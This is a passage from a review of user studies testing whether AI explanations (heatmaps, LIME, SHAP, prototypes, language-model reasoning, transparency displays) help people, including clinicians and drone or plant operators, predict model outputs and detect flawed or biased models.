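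In a second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was right on 94.0% of the posts held back for testing, but on only 57.3% of web pages about the same subjects. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, almost always ones about atheism. A version trained without many of these accidental words scored lower on the test posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Mechanical Turk workers who compared explanations from the two versions were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world, even though it had the lower test score. Every worker saw explanations of some kind, but the result makes sense because people can easily see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism.

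### Predicting what a model will do

Someone who can name a cue may still not understand the model, because they may not know how much the cue matters. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used a stricter test, asking people to predict the model's outputs. They collected data from 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the responses of the 723 who passed their checks, about 30 for each condition on each task.

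Participants studied five pictures with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures that came without explanations. They did this three times. Some learned from the pictures and answers alone, and others also saw one of six kinds of heatmap. A further group saw a heatmap that marked eye-catching parts of the picture and had nothing to do with the model. Colin and colleagues score each method by its Utility:

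Utility = accuracy of people who learned with the explanations / accuracy of people who learned without them

They combine the three rounds into one number. A Utility of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The accuracies below are averages over the rounds.

| | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
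| Accuracy with Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Utility of Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Highest Utility of the six methods | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Utility of the heatmap unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky result is better evidence than the original wolf study for three reasons. It comes from separate groups. Half of the model's answers were wrong, so knowing the animals did not help. The unrelated heatmap also gave no benefit.

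People who had learned with Grad-CAM were equally accurate on both tasks, but its Utility was lower on leaves because people did better there without help. Even perfect predictions on leaves would have given a Utility of only 1.33. Grad-CAM's gain on leaves was not statistically significant, but three methods that score individual pixels did produce significant gains there.

People had plenty of room to improve on the fox task, but no explanation method helped. Colin and colleagues chose kit foxes and red foxes because the network often confuses them. They suggest that knowing which regions the network used is enough to predict its answer when those regions differ as much as snow and grass, but not when they look as similar as the two foxes' ears. In support, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked more alike across the two classes. There were only three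 tasks, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. The fox result, which comes from ImageNet, also covers only one pair of classes.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran similar tests on text and tables. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or whether people in census records earned more than $50,000. Thirty-two undergraduates, some of whom took part twice, made 2,166 predictions about the models' outputs. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples and predicted the output for new cases. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case with the model's output and predicted the output for an edited version. Everyone made the predictions once without explanations and again with them.

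Two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped. LIME raised accuracy on tables by 11.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.4 to 20.1). Prototypes, which here were whole cases instead of patches of photographs, raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points (1.0 to 18.1). No method produced a clear gain on text. These two gains come from 20 comparisons, of which about one would pass the usual significance threshold by chance.

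Colin and colleagues object that people always saw the explanations second, so practice could account for improvements. But practice can't have mattered much, because most of the methods produced little or no improvement even though people had the same practice with them.

One of the failures involved the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model judged to be positive. One method, Anchor, gave the rule that the word "bittersweet" was enough for this output. The edited review had "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and some other changed words, and the model judged it to be negative. Anchor's rule couldn't help people predict this, because it covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet". To predict the effect of a change, people need to know which features the output depends on, and a feature can be sufficient for an output without being necessary.

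Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. On text, LIME had the highest average rating (4.8) but raised the accuracy of participants' predictions by only one percentage point. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions, though their data could not rule out a modest link.

Predicting a model well does not guarantee noticing its mistakes either, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiment showed.

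### Flaws that nobody has pointed out

Real testers don't know in advance whether a model has a flaw. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with a model's answers and one of three kinds of heatmap, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One model was sound, and the others had different defects.

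| Model | Median ratings with the three kinds of heatmap |
|---|---|
| Sound | 4, 4, 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2, 2, 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1, 2, 1 |

The testers firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong. They rejected two other models for the same reason, one with scrambled weights and one that was shown breeds it had never learned. They disagreed about the model that relied on the background. Most testers noticed that its heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. Explanations therefore contributed least to a firm decision on the model for which the testers most needed them. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people may depend less on a model's answers when judging it in a field they know nothing about.

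Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested directly whether it matters that people know what to look for. They told some of their 200 participants about possible spurious cues and told the others nothing. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Everyone rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale, with one of three aids or only the model's answers:

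- a SmoothGrad heatmap, which averages the heatmaps of many slightly altered copies of a picture;
- TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user has chosen, such as stripes;
- the training pictures that most influenced the answer.

| Median rating | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, not told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
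| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No uninformed group rejected the flawed model. Among the informed groups, only the people with TCAV did, and according to the paper this works only for visible cues. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the cue is unknown. The ratings are slightly more favourable to explanations than that conclusion. Uninformed people gave the flawed model a 3 with any of the aids and a 4 without, a difference that the paper marks as significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, they also rated it below the sound model. They became more doubtful, but a tester who still gives a middling rating may not stop a release. The influential training pictures lowered ratings of the sound model just as much, so they did not help people tell the two models apart.

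The paper also compares the explanations by computer, and the results help to explain these ratings. In one test, a model learned to recognise X-rays of young children's hands by a hospital tag that the researchers had pasted on. The heatmaps marked the tag when it was present, but a tester who looks only at X-rays without the tag will never see this. The heatmaps also tended to mark the tag for models that ignored it, so a highlighted tag does not prove that a model is flawed. When the cue was a blurred background, neither heatmaps nor TCAV reliably revealed it, even to someone who knew about it. TCAV is also limited to testing the concepts someone thinks to give it.

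The wolf study avoided almost all of these difficulties. Its cue was large, easy to recognise and present in pictures that the students saw. The two mistakes pointed to it, and the researchers encouraged the students to look for a trick by asking outright how the classifier told the animals apart. All the students had studied machine learning. The study therefore shows that explanations can turn a suspicion about a visible cue into near certainty. It is much weaker evidence that explanations would alert a tester who suspects nothing, or who faces a cue that looks like an ordinary part of the picture.

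A newer study of hate-speech classifiers, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), fits this reading. In a small experiment, participants looked at explanations that scored the words in a text and rated how much the classifier seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings tracked the bias closely with some explanation methods, including one that removes words and records the effect, but not with others. The question told participants which flaw to look for.

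Other researchers have begun using software to suggest the cue. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) breaks down a vision model's internal signals into concepts and picks out those that may be spurious, without anyone labelling the bias first. *SPELUNKA* (2026) searches for unexpected associations in models that link pictures with words, and found, for example, one between smiling and "good person". It then checked associations found in one collection of portraits against a second collection, to make sure that they came from the model and not from the pictures. Such tools could give a tester the hint that participants in the uninformed groups lacked. Someone who knows the subject still has to decide which associations are spurious. For example, a link between snow and wolves is a flaw in an animal classifier but might be useful in a model that predicts where wolves live.

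### Data scientists who misread the charts

Professionals use these tools to inspect their own models, so they might do better than online workers. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists and machine-learning researchers at a large technology company. They gave each one a set of census records, a model that predicted high incomes, and charts that explained the model. About half had SHAP charts. The others had charts of a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per factor, so the charts show the model itself rather than an approximation.

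The researchers built six common problems into the task. For one, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, which produced a strange spike in the chart. On average, participants noticed about 2.5 of the six, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted. Ten of the 11 doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, and eight saw that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model. Spotting either problem takes little skill with charts. Participants missed the other four, which were defects in the data such as the false ages, in three out of four cases.

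They were still confident that they understood the charts (5.6 out of 7). One participant said of the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The participant treated the explanation as a reason to believe the result, when it should have made them suspicious. Some participants trusted the tools partly because the tools were public and popular.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Half of them saw charts with the names rearranged so that the least important factors appeared most important.

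- The rearranged charts lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, but not their ratings of whether it was ready for use.
- About two-thirds of all participants leaned towards using the model.
- For each type of chart, at most 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis showed, although everyone had access to a tutorial.
- People read the additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, and with less effort.

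People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to use the model. These links are correlations, but they suggest that training could help. Everyone in both parts of the study had charts, so the study can't show whether people would have done better with raw data. It does show that people can misread an explanation even when it is nearly exact.

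### Explanations that leave out the reason

Even a careful reader can't find a flaw that the explanation omits. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how much this matters with 41 law students who knew something about how American judges decide on bail. The researchers built a model to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime, and made it use race and gender, which the students had said it should not use. Each student saw either the model's actual rules or one of three simplified explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

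| What the student saw | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The actual rules | 9.1% |
| An explanation that included race and gender | 10% |
| An explanation that left them out | 70% |
| An explanation that left them out and added factors the students considered relevant | 88% |

All three explanations reproduced between 97% and 99% of the model's outputs, so they would have passed a check on their accuracy. This is possible because other facts about a person can predict race. If nearly everyone in a district belongs to one racial group, a rule about the district and a rule about the group give nearly the same results. An explanation can match what a model does while misstating why, even if nobody intends to deceive. Changing only the race in a file and checking whether the output changes would show whether the model uses race.

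With only about ten students per group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The students' written comments also show that they decided mainly by whether race and gender appeared, which was sensible given the information they had. Six other students could ask for different views of the model, including how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to establish a remedy, but the result suggests that testers should be able to question an explanation, not just read the one a developer has chosen.

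An explanation can win undeserved approval by adding material as well as by leaving things out. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports an online experiment on material that makes an explanation more persuasive. All participants saw explanations of a model that discriminated by race or gender, and some also saw additions such as statistics about its accuracy. The researchers concluded that these additions lead people to support a model they should reject. Even true accuracy figures can have this effect, because a model can be accurate on average and still treat one group unfairly.

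## Studies with doctors reading cases

Unlike most participants in the laboratory studies, doctors know the subject and are practised in giving reasons for their judgements. One could therefore argue that the discouraging results from online workers may not apply to doctors, because an expert will notice when a highlighted patch of an X-ray has nothing to do with the disease.

Researchers usually use a reader study to test how AI explanations affect clinicians. Clinicians judge cases alone, then judge the same or matched cases with an AI's answer, and then with its answer and an explanation. The change from the first condition to the second shows the effect of the answer, and the change from the second to the third shows the effect of the explanation. A study that skips the second condition can't separate these effects.

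Practice can also account for part of a gain if doctors always see the explanations last. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists read 912 images without heatmaps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, but it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the heatmaps.

### Heatmaps from a biased model

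Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a much stronger test in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant got nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The cases included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

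The first two cases came without AI and gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. Six came with an AI's predictions, and a random half of the participants also saw heatmaps with these. Three of the six predictions came from a sound model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for instance, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Adding the reported changes to the baseline gives these accuracies:

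| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model hurt clinicians' performance far more than the sound model helped it. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the harm came mainly from clinicians more often diagnosing a disease that the patient did not have. Heatmaps recovered 2.3 percentage points of the loss, which was not statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so heatmaps may have recovered more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse. Clinicians who saw them still did at least 4.9 points worse than their baseline, so heatmaps clearly did not remove the loss.

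The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a heatmap that highlighted bone, whose density reveals a patient's age, but not the lungs. Some clinicians still wrongly diagnosed this patient with pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice such heatmaps and disregard the AI's predictions.

To spot a faulty model from its heatmap, a clinician must know that the colours mark what the model used, see that bone is irrelevant to pneumonia, and conclude that the prediction is worthless, not just that the heatmap is imprecise. The participants had no warning about a flaw, and neither did Adebayo and colleagues' testers when they failed to reject a bad dog classifier. Most participants were fairly young (the median age was 34), and none were recruited as specialists in reading X-rays. Radiologists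 might have done better, but hospital doctors are among the people who would use such a system.

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it, but the clinicians in this study could review it and mostly did not benefit.

### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

A heatmap marks an area of an image but leaves the doctor to guess which feature there influenced the model's output. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this problem in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. Their AI looks for signs that dermatologists use to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole, such as black dots at the edge of the lesion and thick branching lines. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two such signs, then names them and outlines where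 it found them. A dermatologist can then check whether the named signs are in the outlined areas.

In the study, 116 clinicians worked alone in the first phase, with the AI's diagnosis in the second, and with both the diagnosis and an explanation in the third. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas identified and the share of moles correctly called harmless.

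| | Alone | With AI | With AI and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the AI's diagnosis alone. Adding explanations contributed a further 0.9 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). But with explanations, clinicians' trust in the AI's decisions rose by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. They also agreed with the AI slightly more often. Their agreement with its mistakes rose by nearly five points, though not significantly.

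In the third phase, the screen showed how confident the AI was, but clinicians trusted its confident and uncertain predictions almost equally (average scores of 6.95 and 6.96). Their trust depended much more on whether they agreed with the diagnosis (7.55 when they agreed, 4.80 when they did not). Because the explanations always came last, growing familiarity with the task may also have contributed to the higher ratings given with them.

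The AI's signs may be hard to check because dermatologists don't agree on them. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the signs that two clinicians chose for the same picture overlapped by only 0.28 on average, and the AI's signs overlapped with a clinician's by 0.27. The AI agreed with clinicians about as much as they agreed with each other, so a clinician who saw the AI choose a different sign from hers had little reason to conclude that it was mistaken.

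### What eye-tracking adds

The group later repeated the comparison with a better classifier, fewer questions after each picture, and only the sign the AI identified with the highest confidence. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 pictures with the AI's answer, then diagnosed the same pictures with explanations. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, this time a statistically significant gain (p = 0.013).

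The 2.8-point gain was small. Each dermatologist saw eight melanomas and eight moles, so one picture was worth 6.25 points and the gain was less than half a picture per person. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Everyone had also seen the pictures before. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly, but a second look can help even someone who doesn't remember the first.

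The researchers tracked eye movements with webcams for 51 participants and with a more precise device for the other 25. They counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot.

| Average fixations per picture | Dermatologist agreed with the AI | Dermatologist disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| With explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists looked longer when they disagreed with the AI, with or without an explanation. Similarly, clinicians in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of HIV care, said they mostly wanted an explanation when the AI's prediction conflicted with their own view. This is encouraging, because an explanation could change a decision in those cases. But looking longer does not prove that people were checking the reasons. They had more on the screen to look at, and someone who studies a picture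 for longer may also be more likely to disagree. When the AI was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the two phases.

### Marked regions or similar cases

Designers can explain an AI's diagnosis by marking the part of the image that matters or by showing a typical image with the same diagnosis. A 2022 study tested both forms on chest X-rays with 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician read eight cases with advice from a simulated AI, which was right on six and wrong on two. Half saw boxes around the important regions, and half saw an example X-ray. Expert radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation, so the study shows how doctors respond to good-looking explanations, but not what a real model would produce.

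| Physicians' accuracy | Boxes around regions | Similar case |
|---|---|---|
| AI's advice correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI's advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians were more accurate with boxes when the advice was right, but when it was wrong, they failed about three times in four with either form. With boxes, they also decided faster and accepted the advice more quickly, whether or not it was correct. The better accuracy may therefore come from readier acceptance rather than better checking. At the rates in the table, boxes lead to more correct diagnoses as long as the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. That is a practical reason to use them, but not evidence that they help doctors find mistakes. No group received the advice without an explanation, so either form could have been better or worse than the advice alone.

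Physicians gave similar ratings for their confidence and the usefulness of the advice with both forms of explanation, so asking which form they preferred would not have revealed the difference in their decisions.

*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), an observation study of cancer staging, suggests that different types of explanation expose different errors. One type let radiologists verify individual lesions but not judge the reasoning that led from the lesions to a stage. Another followed clinical reasoning more closely and earned the most trust, but took more mental effort. These findings come from interviews, so they are more useful for deciding what to test than for measuring how well radiologists detect errors.

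### Why some clinicians get worse

Averages can hide opposite reactions. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Each clinician judged 65 images alone, with an AI model's estimate, and with both the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between stages. The model was an adapted ProtoPNet, the prototype network from the bird experiments. Its explanations showed parts of earlier scans that resembled the new one, with the ages of those fetuses.

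The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days alone to 15.7 with the estimate and 14.3 with the explanation. The last step was not significant. Six of the ten improved when they got explanations and four got worse. For five of them, the paper also describes how often their estimates fell within the age range the model gave:

| Clinician | Change in error with explanations | Agreement with the model | Comment on the explanations |
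|---|---|---|---|
| A | −7.1 days | 49% → 98% | They improved trust and understanding |
| B | −7.1 days | 29% → 37% | They showed where to look but were sometimes "completely off" |
| C | −1.1 days | 100% → 100% | They helped |
| D | +0.4 days | 100% → 100% | Proof that the model is accurate would be enough |
| E | +4.4 days | 97% → 69% | They "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" |

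The model's average error was 9.4 days, well below that of the clinicians, so moving towards its estimate usually reduced a clinician's error. Clinician A seems to have improved by accepting nearly every estimate, and clinician E got worse by relying less on the model. Neither result requires a change in the clinician's ability to tell good estimates from bad. Clinician B improved a great deal while still disagreeing with the model most of the time, which looks more like learning from the explanation, though practice could also be responsible.

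Nicolson and colleagues used a measure of appropriate reliance suited to numerical estimates. A clinician relies appropriately if she moves towards the model's estimate when it is closer to the truth than her first one, and doesn't when it is further away. By this measure, reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them, which was again not a significant difference.

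Trust did not rise, unlike among the dermatologists. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, which could be chance. Participants ended the study less comfortable with the idea of using such a model in their practice (from 4.3 to 3.5). Several found the comparisons confusing, and one noted that the boxes sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the front. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so an explanation based on visual resemblance did not match how they work.

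Neither age nor clinical experience predicted who would benefit, but ten people are too few to rule out such a link. People who afterwards called the explanations helpful tended to have improved more (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and change in error). Nicolson and colleagues contrast this with a study by Nagendran and colleagues, in which doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), intensive-care doctors examined a mannequin, reviewed the data of six simulated patients with sepsis, and prescribed fluids and drugs for the next hour with safe or unsafe advice from an AI. Their ratings of the explanations' usefulness also did not correlate with how much they looked at them. A hospital may therefore learn little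 about how well its staff use explanations by asking whether they like them.

### Written explanations from language models

A language model can give its reasons in the form doctors use with each other. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups. Everyone diagnosed the same 20 cases from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One group worked without GPT-4's output, and the other three each saw it in a different format.

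| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. Only step-by-step reasoning produced a significant gain, which was also significantly larger than the gains from the other two formats. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

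The last column does not support that conclusion, because radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who got the diagnosis with hardly any explanation. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also produced one more correct answer in the 20 cases, so that group had better advice. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning remained in a statistical model that accounted for whether the advice was correct. But it was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. On those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis. As Spitzer and colleagues point out, this test may be too strict because it leaves out cases where the AI made a larger difference.

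Doctors followed a wrong first choice most often when the AI gave a ranked list of diagnoses, perhaps because the AI seemed to have already considered the alternatives. Doctors learn to list alternative diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early, so this result is a reason for caution about formats that resemble good practice.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports that a model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians identify rare blood diseases. When the model's answers were biased, most of this benefit disappeared, and adding its reasoning or further analysis did not restore it.

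### Where experience protected

Experience offers some protection against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms for signs of cancer with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the AI's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Correct ratings | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
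|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still misread most of the mammograms that came with one. The figures show that wrong advice can mislead experts. They don't measure the added effect of an explanation, so it is unclear whether one would have protected the radiologists.

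To test the reply that experts can check explanations, researchers need to find out whether explanations help experts *more* than novices, particularly when the AI is wrong. The existing results point in different directions:

- In the first melanoma study, clinicians with more practice in examining magnified pictures of skin gained slightly more from explanations (a correlation of 0.2). The group that rarely did such examinations had the highest accuracy with the AI's answer alone and lost the most when explanations appeared.
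- In the second, years of experience had no correlation with the gain (−0.08). Years in the profession are a cruder measure than practice at the task, which may explain the difference.
- In the chest X-ray comparison, boxes helped radiologists more than similar cases did only when the AI reported low confidence. They helped the other physicians only when it reported high confidence. Both results apply to correct advice. Radiologists' ratings of how useful the advice was also depended more on whether it was right, so they did recognise its quality better.
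- In the study of rare blood diseases, specialists gained nothing from the model's diagnoses, presumably because they already knew most of what it could tell them.

The best evidence for the reply comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024). Radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with either a plain AI or one that explained its answers. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the plain AI and 83.8% with the explained one. The difference was significant, and practice can't account for it because separate groups used the two AIs. Both groups found 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. Calculated from balanced accuracy, the false alarm rate was about 32% of healthy cases with the plain AI and about 23% with the explained one.

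This fits the verification theory. A radiologist can check whether a lesion is visible by looking, and a hint about where to look makes that easier. It is harder to tell from a marked area of an X-ray whether pneumonia is causing an elderly patient's breathing trouble. Expertise helps when it lets a person check the AI's answer. Jabbour and colleagues' participants needed to understand what the explanations revealed about the model, and being a doctor doesn't guarantee that understanding. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, found that explanations also made lay people better at classifying radiology reports as normal or abnormal.

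*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review of the wider literature, found that senior clinicians as a group trusted AI less than junior ones, which makes sense because they have less to gain from it. But individual clinicians often could not tell which recommendations to trust.

### From test cases to patients

Many of these studies report benefits, but their methods are often weak. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images, and called this research "methodologically fragile". They automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. They concluded that explanations based on examples or medical concepts were associated with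 better decisions in several studies, while heatmaps and similar displays more often improved clinicians' opinions. But marked regions beat similar cases in the chest X-ray comparison, so this ranking is not settled.

Much of the evidence on trust also comes from what doctors say. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (2024) reviewed seven imaging studies. Four linked explanations to higher trust, two found little or no effect and one was unclear. In one of the four, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, but this does not show whether they had good reason to trust the system more. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) examined whether trust matched the system's competence, and 11 of its 57 studies reported that it did. Three of the 11 also reported problems such as overreliance, particularly when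 explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

Even the larger experiments simplify medical work. In most, participants read prepared cases on a screen, could not examine the patient or order another test, and knew that no patient would suffer if they were wrong. They might take more care on a ward, or less if 30 other patients were waiting. The researchers also chose how often disease and AI errors occurred. Half of the pictures in the second melanoma study showed melanomas, and doctors had considered every lesion suspicious enough to remove for testing. In an ordinary clinic most lesions are plainly harmless, so doctors who habitually accepted the AI's alarms would perform many more unnecessary operations for each cancer found.

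Most participants were also using the system for the first time. A doctor who used it for months could learn from biopsies and patients' recoveries which kinds of advice tend to be wrong, and might then recognise a bad explanation. She might also stop reading the explanations after seeing many correct answers. Nicolson and colleagues call for studies that follow clinicians as they use a system repeatedly, with and without training.

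## Simulator studies of vehicles, drones and robots that show their perception and plans

For a moving machine, the explanation is usually a live display of what it has detected, its planned actions and their predicted results. Someone watching a drone can see within seconds whether it turns where the display indicated, whereas a doctor may wait weeks for a biopsy to confirm or refute an AI's diagnosis. Researchers mostly test these displays in simulators or with videos, where they can stage failures without hurting anyone.

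### Measuring what an operator knows

An operator needs situation awareness to know when to step in, and researchers can test it with questions that have right answers. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), they freeze the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask, for example, which drone will run out of fuel first. They score the answers against the simulator's records, so feeling well informed doesn't raise an operator's score. But the freezes interrupt the work, and operators lose points for facts they didn't memorise because they could look them up at a glance.

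The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate their own awareness afterwards. Its ten ratings cover how much attention the situation demanded, how much the person could supply, and how well they understood what was happening:

SART score = understanding − (demand − supply)

Operators who have misread the situation but feel calm and informed will score well on SART, which asks them to rate their own awareness. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) describe an experiment that tested a more transparent display with both SART and SAGAT, which pauses the simulation to question operators about the situation. The display improved scores on SAGAT but not on SART. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

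Takeover time is how long a person needs to regain control after a warning or a failure. *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier studies in which a display showed drivers how uncertain the car was. Takeover times were shorter in both studies, but drivers' trust rose in one and fell in the other, so trust ratings alone would not have shown that both displays helped drivers react.

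Researchers also measure workload, because a display that informs people can also distract them from the road. In the standard questionnaire, NASA-TLX, participants rate how demanding a task was. Researchers can also get evidence that doesn't depend on participants' opinions by tracking their eyes or measuring their performance on a second task done at the same time.

### Drones, robots and power stations

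In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a team of unmanned vehicles through a computer. For every mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of the eight missions at each level, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or intelligence reports. As transparency rose, participants performed better and trusted the agent more. Their workload and response times did not increase, although earlier research had found that transparency increased both.

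Few experiments with tabular data or photographs have had results this good. This may be partly because these operators had information the agent lacked, unlike a loan officer who sees only the facts the model used.

Other experiments have had similar results. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 of them, just over half in military settings. Four measured how well operators accepted or rejected a machine's proposals, and in three of these, transparency increased both correct acceptances and correct rejections. In signal detection terms, this is a gain in sensitivity, which explanations of single decisions have seldom produced. Transparency increased workload in only two of the 17 experiments. In one of these, people supervised a robot whose messages also included what it was trying to avoid. They had more to read, but their awareness and performance did not improve.

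The review also covers three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear plant operators. The first two added several features to the operators' screens, including displays of automatic activity next to the components concerned. Operators found the work less complex, responded faster and noticed more deviations from normal running. In the third, an agent started up the whole plant, and separate displays showed what it was doing. With these displays, operators noticed fewer deviations and verified less information than without them. van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that the extra displays drew attention away from the plant. The third experiment also used a different kind of automation, which may partly explain the different result.

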